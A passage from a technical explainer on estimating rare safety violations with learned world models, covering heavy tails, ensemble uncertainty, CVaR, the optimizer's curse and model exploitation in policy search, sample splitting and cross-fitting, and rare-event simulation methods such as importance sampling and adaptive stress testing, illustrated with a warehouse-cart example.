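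Rare large deviations, or heavy tails, can lead a model to underestimate violations even when there is only one typical outcome. Suppose the cart's stops have a standard deviation of 5 cm on 99% of approaches and 15 cm on the 1% where the wheels slip. The controller then has a violation in 4.6% of shifts. A single normal distribution fitted to all the stops has a standard deviation of 5.2 cm and gives a violation rate of 0.3%, because the slips cause nearly all the violations but barely change the overall variance.

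The oil patch example showed that dependence between two state variables matters. Dependence over time also matters and is easier to overlook. Suppose a cart follows an aisle for 50 steps, and the tilt of the floor pushes it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. If the tilt changes at every step, the pushes partly cancel, and the cart ends more than 20 cm to the right in 0.2% of runs. If each aisle has one constant tilt, the pushes add up, and the cart ends that far to the right in 34% of runs. A model whose state omits the tilt samples a new push at every step, so it gives an estimate of 0.2% in both cases.

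At the loading dock, redrawing the noise at every stop makes the estimate too high. If all 50 stops in a shift miss the aim by the same amount, and that amount has a standard deviation of 5 cm across shifts, 0.003% of shifts have a violation. Drawing a new miss for each stop gives the cart 50 separate chances to cross the line and raises the estimate to 0.16%.

### Randomness in the world and uncertainty about the model

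The cart's stops vary because the world is random, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer may also be unsure where the stops are centred because the logs contain too few of them. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Chua and colleagues represent the randomness with a network that outputs a probability distribution, and the lack of knowledge with the disagreement within an ensemble of such networks.

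Suppose five networks predict average stops of 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 m, all with a spread of 5 cm. The estimated safety cost depends on how the rollouts combine them:

| Method | Estimated safety cost |
|---|---|
| Average the five means and ignore the spread | 0% |
| Average the five means and keep the 5 cm spread | 0.16% |
| Pick a network at random for each step | 0.88% |
| Pick a network at random for each rollout | 0.87% |

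Averaging the networks' means hides their disagreement, and ignoring the spread also hides the randomness. Picking networks at random keeps both. The two random schemes give almost the same total here because violations are rare and each approach is a separate chance of a violation. Keeping one network for a whole rollout also lets the engineer group the results by network, which gives separate estimates of 0.004%, 0.03%, 0.16%, 0.79% and 3.4%. Their average is within the budget, but the highest estimate is far above it.

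Keeping one network per rollout also splits the variance of the total cost $C$ into two parts. With $b$ the network,

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid b)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid b]\big).$$

The left part of the sum is the randomness that the networks predict, and the right part is their disagreement.

The two schemes can give very different answers when effects accumulate. If the networks disagree about a constant sideways push, with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, picking a new network at every step lets the errors partly cancel, as the changing tilt did. The final position then has a standard deviation of 7 cm, compared with 50 cm when keeping one network throughout. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) makes the same point for Gaussian processes. Its simulation methods keep the correlation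 between successive predictions, because the predictions all come from the same unknown function.

In Chua and colleagues' control experiments, the sampling scheme made little difference, but the type of model mattered more. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task, and single deterministic networks did worst. However, the experiments measured reward rather than rare harm, and the controller replanned after every real step, which corrects errors that would remain in a long rollout.

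### When extra noise makes the estimate too high

Sampling from an ensemble can also overestimate the safety cost, because it adds the networks' disagreement to the real randomness. Suppose the real stops average 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The networks have learned that standard deviation, but their predicted averages vary around 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Picking a new network at each step gives a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+4^2}\approx 6.4$ cm. The estimated safety cost is then 4.4%, although the true cost is 0.16%, and the warehouse would reject a controller that is well within the budget.

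Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) show in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, in a simple system, the usual step-by-step sampling quickly spreads the simulated paths more widely than the real ones. Their method, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution. It combines them, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and removes most of the extra spread. It also ends a rollout when the accumulated uncertainty becomes too large.

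Infoprop assumes that the ensemble has negligible bias and doesn't underestimate the real randomness, at least in the region where the method uses it. A model that has learned a spread of 5 cm instead of 6 cm violates that assumption. Ending rollouts early lowers the estimated cost, as false endings do, unless the evaluator assigns a cost to an early ending. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) counts leaving the well-known region as a failure when assessing safety. This is cautious, but it would inflate an estimate of the real failure rate.

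### Averages over the worst episodes

Even with a perfect model, the expected cost can hide a small chance of great harm. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) objects to planning on expected trajectory cost alone for this reason, because it ignores the shape of the distribution and may lead to very risky behavior. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For a level $\alpha$, such as 99%, it averages the worst share $1-\alpha$:

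$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cost at which the worst 1% begins. Suppose 99% of shifts cost \$100 in routine wear and 1% include an accident and cost \$10,000. A model that simulates only half as many accidents gives these results:

| Measure | True value | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
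| Mean cost | \$199 | \$149.50 | 25% too low |
| CVaR at 99% | \$10,000 | \$5,050 | about 50% too low |

The model is wrong only about the worst 1% of shifts. CVaR averages only those shifts, while the mean averages all of them, so the error in dollars is 100 times as large in CVaR. If the model simulated no accidents, both measures would be \$100, so the mean would be 50% too low and CVaR 99% too low.

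CVaR adds little when an episode's cost is either 0 or 1. If the violation probability is $p$, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $p/(1-\alpha)$, capped at 1. At the 95% level, the cart's true violation probability of 2.1% gives a CVaR of 0.42 and the estimated 0.16% gives 0.032, so the relative error is unchanged.

### Tests of generative models

Generative models can in principle produce several distinct outcomes and heavy tails. The two main kinds are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample by removing the noise in stages, and flow-matching models, which learn a smooth path from noise to data. *STITCH-OPE* uses diffusion to generate short stretches of a trajectory in one pass, steers them toward the candidate policy's behavior, joins them, and averages the returns of the joined trajectories. Its scores, like the other benchmark results, concern average return, not rare accidents.

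Weather forecasting provides better tests of the tails, although it has no policy to evaluate. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models on temperatures over land in 2022, one that uses diffusion and one trained on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards simulated outcomes for being close to the real one and for differing from each other. Both predicted record heat at nearly the right frequency, with the number of observed records equal to 94–97% of the number forecast. For either model, at most 21% of the observed records were hotter than every simulated outcome, compared with 39–45% for a leading physics-based ensemble. When that ensemble was statistically corrected with a normal distribution, it forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, so a normal distribution can also have too heavy a tail.

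*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two kinds of model on tropical cyclones, with less reassuring results. Both predicted the storms' positions better than the physics-based ensemble in most cases but underestimated their strongest winds, especially in the earlier part of the forecast. The main training dataset underestimates these winds too, and the models' predicted intensities stayed close to those in the dataset even after further training on other data. A generative model can therefore learn too thin a tail from its data. For one typhoon, the physics-based forecasts split into several clusters of possible positions, which an average position can't represent.

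How a model represents the state can matter too. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared flow matching with models trained on the continuous ranked probability score, checking how often the predicted intervals contained the true value in four simulated physical systems. Flow matching was less reliable than the score-trained models on a compressed version of the state, but about as reliable on the full state. Compression made the score-trained models only slightly less reliable, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. Models can also produce too much spread. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports a good overall match to a climate model's mean, variance and skewness, but exaggerated variability in a few places.

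In *Radial Tail Repair*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) looked much further into the tails. They trained diffusion models on 25,000 artificial samples with heavy tails. The models were reasonably accurate up to values that only one sample in 10,000 exceeds, but produced too few samples beyond that. The warehouse's budget of one violation in 5,000 approaches is barely inside that range, and a budget stricter than one in 10,000 would be outside it. Heavier-tailed noise is an obvious remedy, but it can make learning harder, a trade-off that the same researchers examine in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026). In one model with such noise, the far tail was almost the same as that of an untrained control, so it came mainly from the chosen noise rather than the data.

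Cherkaoui and colleagues instead correct the samples after training. They fit a standard formula for heavy tails to the most extreme real and generated samples, then move the generated extremes outward to match the real ones. This greatly improved the tails for artificial and rainfall data, but it could overcorrect the most extreme wildfire sizes. The fit needs at least 300 real samples from the tail. The warehouse could take these from the operator's longest overshoots, but it would have to assume that stops near the edge have the same tail as stops around 0.5 m.

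## What happens when a policy is judged by the model it was trained in?

In most of the examples so far, an engineer designed the candidate policy without using the learned model. In practice, an algorithm often uses the model to search for a policy with a low simulated cost, and the engineer then uses that same simulated cost as the estimate. The search favors policies whose cost the model underestimates, so the estimate is likely to be too low even if the model's errors average to zero over all policies.

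### The optimizer's curse

The simplest form of this problem is the optimizer's curse, also known as the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an option chosen for its good estimate will on average turn out worse than that estimate, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted in the forum article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. If their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser can expect to be disappointed by that amount.

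With safety costs, the lowest estimate wins. If $\hat J_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the cost $J_i$ of policy $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat J_i\big]\le \min_i J_i.$$

Suppose the warehouse compares 20 controllers that all have a true violation rate of 2% per shift. The estimation errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates then averages about 0.9%, which is under the 1% budget. The curse gets worse with more candidates:

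| Controllers compared | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that it is under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99% |

The controller that the warehouse chooses has a true rate of 2% in every row.

The curse is weaker when the candidates' true values are further apart, a conclusion Smith and Winkler (2007) kept when they corrected some of their simulation results. It is also weaker when the errors are correlated, which is likely if one learned model produces all 20 estimates. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the lowest estimate averages 1.2%. But choosing a different controller doesn't remove the part of the error that all the estimates share.

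Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. If the true rates of similar controllers average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the estimate and the prior expectation get equal weight, and an estimate of 0.9% becomes 1.45%. The adjustment requires a realistic idea of how dangerous such controllers usually are, which the warehouse may not have.

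### When training finds the model's errors

A training algorithm can try far more than 20 policies, and it can adjust each one to benefit from the model's errors. Researchers call this model exploitation. The error in an estimate depends on the states that the policy reaches, and training changes which states those are.

Suppose the cart's model predicts no risk at one unusual combination of load and brake wear, where the true risk is 0.1% per approach. A controller designed outside the model might meet that combination on 1% of its approaches, so the error would lower its estimated cost by 0.05 percentage points per shift. A controller trained in the model could learn to bring about that combination and stay in it, and the same error would then lower its estimated cost by about 5 points.

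Training with a cost budget also uses up the safety margin that might have compensated for the model's error. Suppose an algorithm tries to stop the cart as close to the trucks as the budget allows, using the model that has learned a spread of 5 cm instead of 6 cm. It would aim for about 0.823 m, where the simulated safety cost reaches the 1% budget. The true cost there is 7.7%, compared with 2.1% at 0.8 m.

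*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that imperfect models are nearly always exploitable, meaning that some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, this is true of every imperfect model on any policy set that includes all sufficiently small changes to some policy. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases where all the policies have the same value, in the model or in reality.

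The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If a change improves the simulated result but worsens the real one, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If no policy has such a change, the order of all policies must be the same in the model as in reality. The result also holds for sets of nearly optimal policies, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't rule out misranking.

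The theorem doesn't show that training will find a misranked pair or that the mistake will matter. The paper therefore also bounds its size. Let $\delta$ be the largest one-step total variation and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in reality, where

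$$\varepsilon=\frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta+H-1}.$$

For $H=50$, the largest possible total cost is 50. A one-step error of 0.0002 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5, but the error of 0.088 in the cart's model gives about 41, so the bound rules out very little there. The bound also concerns only the order of two policies, not whether either meets a budget.

### Four justifications that fail together

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize decisions, and report an improvement. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers read the remaining 111 papers. Of the 55 that qualified, 53 used a model to evaluate the policy, and 35 of these used exactly the same model to find it. Only nine of the 53 gave confidence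 intervals for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization.

Many of the papers didn't justify the method. Those that did usually relied on one or more of these arguments:

- The model is accurate on held-out data, stable when refitted, and well calibrated.
- The historical decisions were random.
- The model is correctly specified, meaning that it is flexible enough to represent the truth.
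- Separate samples provide the model that chooses the policy and the model that evaluates it.

Bastani and colleagues give two counterexamples showing that these conditions are not sufficient, even together. The conditions seem sufficient because the first three suggest that the predictions have little bias, and sample splitting should make any remaining errors independent of the choice of policy.

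The first example has an incorrectly specified model but meets the other conditions. Suppose the benefit of a drug dose $t$ between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line to its maximum at $t=0.99$, then falls to zero at $t=1$. The historical doses are uniformly random, and the analyst has unlimited data. A straight line through zero fits very well, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the dose with the highest predicted benefit is $t=1$, where the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because each half gives the same line.

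The second example meets all four conditions. Each person has a trait $x$, which is zero on average, and an outcome of $bx$ plus noise wherever they live. In the past, nearly everyone went to location B, and a random few went to location A. The data therefore barely distinguish an effect of $x$ everywhere from an effect of $x$ only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, divides the effect about equally between the two:

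$$\hat y=\tfrac{b}{2}\,x+\tfrac{b}{2}\,x\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{B}].$$

The model estimates the effect of $x$ correctly for B but estimates only half of it for A. If $b=1$, a person with $x=-1$ has an expected outcome of −1 in both A and B, but the model predicts −0.5 in A. The optimized policy therefore sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A. The model predicts an average gain of $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, over sending everyone to B, but the true gain is zero. A second ridge regression on independent data would divide the effect in the same way and predict the same false gain.

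This example depends on A being very rare. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the bias eventually disappears as data accumulates if the model is correctly specified. In their proof, A becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so the bias persists. Safety logs can be similar, because a careful operator rarely takes the actions whose effects matter most.

They also built an artificial version of refugee matching, in which an agency tries to raise employment by choosing where to send refugees, and each location has limited places. Their version had 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a score for the person and a score for the location, so no one benefited more than anyone else from a particular location. With every place filled, all assignments had the same expected employment rate, so no policy could do better than random assignment.

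The researchers trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees and then optimized the assignment of 1,000 others. They used the algorithm and evaluation method from the original 2018 study of refugee matching. The model-based estimate of the employment gain was around 60%, and published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

Gradient-boosted trees had the most extreme bias. Bastani and colleagues describe them as powerful but not very stable, so this result is weaker evidence against stable models. The other two models, a penalized logistic regression and honest random forests, had moderate bias. The researchers caution against ranking the three, because in other versions of the simulation those two were more biased than the trees.

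In the simulation, each policy was also evaluated with new models trained on resampled data. This didn't reduce the bias for logistic regression. It reduced the bias for trees, though not by enough, and nearly removed it for forests. In other versions of the simulation, however, the forests had sizable errors in both directions. Resampled data overlaps with the original, so the simulation didn't test completely separate data, and the case against sample splitting relies on the two mathematical examples.

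Reweighting gave the right answer on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous, because they are large enough to make a model look accurate but too small for reweighting to check that accuracy reliably.

### Estimates for real refugees

The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain when there is none, but not that the published gains were false. Bastani and colleagues shared their critique with the original researchers, who then checked their results without relying on the model alone. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, could do this because the agency's past assignments had been close to random. These are some of their estimated gains in the employment rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence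 intervals:

| Analysis | Model-based | Reweighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Newer data, refugees assigned together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer data, refugees assigned as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

Across all ten analyses, Bansak and colleagues report 30 estimates that use reweighting or a doubly robust correction. Of these, 21 are higher than the corresponding model-based estimate, and six have intervals that extend below zero. The estimates share much of the same data, so they are far from 30 independent tests. They make it unlikely that the published gains were entirely false, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a bias of several points.

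Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have made their models' estimates conservative. If some refugees do better in particular locations, a regularized model may detect enough of these differences to find a good assignment while underestimating their size. In the ridge example, no such differences existed, but regularization made them appear in the model's estimates. Regularization can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, depending on facts the analyst doesn't know.

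Both papers concern a single decision per person, so applying their results to long rollouts is an inference. A sequential policy affects later states as well as immediate outcomes, which gives the optimizer more errors to exploit. The bias could well be larger for rollouts, but neither paper measured it in that setting.

### Why a second model can share the blind spot

An obvious remedy is to train the controller in one model and evaluate it in another, fitted to the other half of the logs. Write the estimate from model $k$ as

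$$\hat J_k(\pi)=J_c(\pi)+b(\pi)+n_k(\pi),$$

where $b$ is an error that both models share and $n_k$ is random error from the particular half. If the halves are independent, the second model removes the bias from selecting a policy with a lucky $n_1$. It doesn't remove the bias from selecting a policy with a favorable $b$.

In the example of 20 controllers, suppose the shared and random errors have equal variance and their sum has the same standard deviation of 0.6 points. The first model's lowest estimate still averages 0.9%, and the second model's estimate for that controller averages 1.4%. The true rate is 2%, so the split removes only half of the bias. It would remove all of the bias if the error were purely random, and none if the error were purely shared.

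Models fitted to different halves of the same logs are likely to share errors, because the behavior policy avoided the same situations in both. Neither half of the operator's log contains many stops on the steel plate near the edge, so both models may learn a spread of 5 cm. The earlier log with 200 wet approaches and a true violation rate of 0.1% has the same problem. If the first 100 wet approaches contain no violation, there is a 90% chance that the other 100 contain none. Two models that count violations would then both estimate a safety cost of zero.

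Judging the policy with a second model of a different type might avoid errors caused by the first model's form, but all 53 papers in Bastani and colleagues' survey used the same type for training and judging. A different type also can't supply data missing from the logs. Logs from another operator who drives closer to the edge would probably help more than another split of the same logs.

### Cross-fitting

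Cross-fitting uses all the data by dividing it into parts and predicting the outcomes in each part with a model fitted to the others. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested it on rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Li fitted each rule to the same data used to evaluate it. In eight settings with known treatment effects, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was 6–39% too high. Cross-fitting only the outcome model made the bias 16–36% larger.

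The rule partly selects people whose outcomes were good by chance. A doubly robust estimate starts with predicted outcomes and adds a weighted average of the differences between observed and predicted outcomes. A model fitted to the same people has already fitted some of this chance variation, so the differences are small. A cross-fitted model predicts each person's outcome without training on that person, so the differences still contain the chance variation, and the correction adds it to the estimate.

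Li also tried splitting the data before learning any rules, then evaluating each rule on people whose data it hadn't used. This reduced the bias by 58–92%, but it estimates how well the learning procedure works, not the value of the rule learned from all the data. When Li compared the results with that rule's value in two of the settings, splitting still removed 89% and 69% of the error.

These results have a narrow basis. Seven of the eight settings use the same people's characteristics with different simulated outcomes, and there was no material optimism in three datasets from randomized trials. A pure rollout estimate also has no correction term, so cross-fitting needn't make it worse. But the order of the steps still matters, because if the warehouse trains a controller on all its logs and then fits a separate evaluation model to half of them, the controller has already used that half.

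### Easier policies to evaluate and better models

One can also choose a policy partly for how well the data can evaluate it. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) consider both a policy's expected improvement and its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of a reweighted estimate. The policy with the highest z-score stays close to the behavior policy and makes a small but well-supported improvement. Beyond that point, every gain in expected performance lowers the z-score. The final evaluation uses reweighting on separate test data rather than the model that helped choose the policy.

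Suppose again that the cart's operator aimed for 0.8 m on one approach in 20, at random. Reweighting is a feasible way to evaluate a controller that aims for 0.8 m on one approach in ten and otherwise behaves like the operator, because 1,300 logged shifts would be about as informative as 100 shifts with the controller itself. But this controller captures much less of the possible benefit than one that always aims for 0.8 m, which reweighting can't evaluate.

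Another approach is to correct the model where a policy might exploit it. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated trajectories and asking which is more realistic. Training then raises the model's probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the other. The question has to be about realism rather than success, because a person asked which trajectory is better might choose one where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall, and so reinforce the error.

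RENEW starts more of these trajectories in states where an ensemble of models disagrees, since exploitation is most likely where data is scarce. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from randomly chosen starting states raised it to 93.2%. A program that knew the true transitions made the comparisons, so the experiment didn't test human judgment.

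Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement but did not test whether the repaired model estimated a trained policy's true cost more accurately. With 97.2% accuracy, 76% of 50-step rollouts would contain at least one error if errors occurred at the average rate, and a policy trained in the model could encounter them more often. The method can also miss errors that all the models in the ensemble share, and people may not notice subtle ones. They would probably object to a simulated cart that passed through a truck, but not to stopping positions that varied by 5 cm instead of 6 cm.

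## How can rare failures be found and counted inside a learned simulator?

Training in a model searches for a policy with a low simulated cost. A tester can instead keep the policy fixed and search for conditions in which it fails, either to find any failure (falsification) or to estimate how probable failure is (rare-event simulation).

The difference between finding failures and counting them matters because a failure is often easy to find. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, causing a crash no controller could avoid. In the cart's model, a simulated stop at 1.02 m shows that the controller can break the rule, but not whether it does so in 0.16% of shifts or 68%.

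### Why plain sampling is expensive

Plain sampling runs $n$ rollouts and reports the share that fail. If the true share in the model is $q$, the standard error relative to $q$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{nq}}.$$

When the failure probability $q$ is small, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 simulated failures. If $q$ is 1 in 100,000, that requires about 10 million rollouts. For the cart, suppose each rollout is one approach and the model's stopping positions are normally distributed around the aim of 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The 1.0 m line is then four standard deviations past the aim, so the violation probability is 0.0032% and the engineer needs about 3.2 million simulated approaches. A small network could simulate that many, but a model that generates video probably couldn't.

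### Importance sampling

Importance sampling appeared earlier as a way to reweight logged episodes for a new policy. Here the policy stays the same, and the weights correct for a deliberate change to the model's randomness. The engineer draws outcomes $x_i$ from a distribution $g$ that makes failures common, then multiplies each failure by how much more or less probable it was under the model's own distribution $\hat p$:

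$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}],\qquad w(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)}{g(x)}.$$

In the cart example, suppose $g$ has the same spread but a mean of 1.0 m. Half of the simulated stops are then violations. A stop just past the line gets a weight of 1/2,981, and one at 1.05 m gets about 1/163,000. The average reaches a relative standard error of 10% after only about 450 approaches.

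Whole shifts need more care because the weights multiply over the steps. Changing the sampling distribution for all 50 approaches in a shift would make the variance explode, as it does with reweighted logs. If each rollout changes the distribution for only one approach, chosen at random, and the weights account for that choice, about 450 simulated shifts are enough.

But the estimate of 0.003% per approach still depends on the model, and importance sampling doesn't correct the model's misfitted spread. It does make it easy to try other spreads, because the engineer can reweight the same 450 stops. Reweighting them for the true spread of 6 cm gives 0.043%, more than 13 times as high, with a relative standard error of about 8%. However, the engineer can't determine from the simulation which spread is right.

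### Finding where to sample

It's obvious where the cart fails. In a traffic simulator with hundreds of random inputs it isn't, and the cross-entropy method looks for a good sampling distribution automatically:

1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current sampling distribution, starting with the model's own.
2. Keep the most dangerous share, such as the worst 10%. If more than that share fail, keep all the failures.
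3. Weight the kept rollouts by $\hat p/g$, and fit the next sampling distribution to them.
4. Repeat, then draw a fresh batch for the final estimate.

With large batches, the mean stop in the cart's sampling distribution would move from 0.80 m to 0.888, 0.966 and then 1.011 m. After three rounds, sampling is about as efficient as with the hand-picked mean of 1.0 m. The method's name comes from step 3, which minimizes a measure of the difference between the fitted distribution and the ideal one, the model's distribution restricted to failures.

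Multilevel splitting doesn't need a new sampling distribution. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, using levels of increasing danger:

$$P(x>1.0)=P(x>0.864)\,P(x>0.916\mid x>0.864)\cdots P(x>1.0\mid x>0.986).$$

With a further level at 0.955 m, the factors for the cart are 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 32%, which multiply to 0.0032%. The engineer draws a batch of stops, records the share that pass the first level and discards those that fall short. The engineer then copies the remaining stops, altering each copy slightly at random, to form the next batch. A rule for accepting or rejecting the changes ensures that the copies follow the model's distribution of stops past that level. If the stops in each batch were independent, about 19,000 in total would give a relative standard error of 10%. Because copies resemble one another, more are needed.

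### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, the method of Lee and colleagues, searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances $x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}$ that ends in a failure. Disturbances are whatever the policy doesn't control, such as wind or other drivers. In a learned model they would include the random draws of the next state. The method treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in its own right:

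1. A search algorithm picks a disturbance.
2. The simulator applies it, and the policy under test reacts.
3. The algorithm receives the reward $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, which is higher for more likely disturbances.
4. If the episode ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a large penalty.

The log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure has the highest total. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional term that distinguishes between episodes without a failure. For the cart, this term could be the distance left to the line, so that an episode reaching 0.95 m would count as closer to a violation than one reaching 0.70 m.

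Monte Carlo tree search, a common search algorithm, builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and samples promising branches more often, while still trying the neglected ones. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, to find likely near-misses between two or three aircraft. A variant runs an old and a new system in parallel and searches for cases where only the new one fails, which is close to the comparison the warehouse needs for its controller.

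The result is a failure scenario, not an estimate of the safety cost. The most likely failure sequence might have a probability of one in a million, but 1,000 other sequences with a probability of one in ten million each would together be 100 times as likely.

### A highway test with learned drivers

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, combined a learned model with the cross-entropy method. Their simulator had hand-built physics, but its human drivers were networks trained on recordings of American highway traffic. They trained several of these drivers with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network drives and a second tries to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The first earns more reward when the second does worse. They then fitted a normal distribution to 404 of the network weights,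 so that each draw from it gave a slightly different driver.

The test put the automated car on 2 km of highway with five others. A rollout counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold. To find a sampling distribution, the researchers ran 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, and in the best setting kept the worst 1% of each. These are their estimates for a car that steers by laser measurements, in dangerous rollouts per million, with standard errors:

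| Method | Rollouts in the estimate | Strictest threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method helped with the rarest events and made no difference at the loosest threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain sampling, based on how many more dangerous rollouts the new distribution produced. That figure excludes the 500,000 rollouts used to find the distribution. When those are included, a single estimate at the strictest threshold took no fewer rollouts than plain sampling.

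For a second, camera-steered car, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds, by a third to more than a half. This may be chance, because the plain estimates were noisy and all four thresholds used the same rollouts. A sampling distribution that misses some kinds of crash would also produce this pattern.

O'Kelly and colleagues say that the probability is meaningful only if the distribution of traffic can be estimated well. They argue that the search can still find dangerous scenarios when that distribution is wrong. This seems right, since a scenario can be examined separately from its predicted frequency.

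### Samplers that miss a failure region

Suppose the cart also breaks a rule if it stops short of 0.6 m, because a worker could step into the gap in front of it. This line is also four standard deviations from the aim, so the model's true violation probability doubles to 0.0063%. Under the sampling distribution centred on 1.0 m, a stop short of 0.6 m has a probability of about $6\times10^{-16}$, and any such stop would have a weight of at least 26 billion. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but 450 approaches would give about 0.003%, half the right answer, with a reported relative error of about 10%.

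Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this example. They also demonstrate it on an artificial problem with two main ways to fail. A cross-entropy search limited to a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimate was about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was under 5% at most of the rarity levels tested. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two normal distributions did well, but a tester has to know that two are needed.

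Their own method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound. It assumes that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. For the cart, this would mean that a heavier load or more worn brakes never turn a violation into a safe stop. Every simulated safe stop then proves that all milder conditions are safe as well. The method proceeds in two stages:

1. Train a network to separate failures from safe outcomes, then lower its threshold for calling something a failure until everything it still calls safe is proven safe.
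2. Find the most probable point in each part of the resulting failure region, and use importance sampling with a normal distribution centred on each of these points.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least the true failure probability. Arief and colleagues tested this on a car following another that speeds up and brakes at random for a minute. They say that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Plots of sampled crashes supported the assumption in that test, but it can fail in other cases. For example, a light cart might skid on the steel plate where a heavy one grips. The bound also applies only to the simulator, not to the real system.

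An upper bound is poorly suited to comparing two good controllers. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the network's best guess at the failure region instead of the enlarged one. This method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, but without the enlarged region it can miss failures again.

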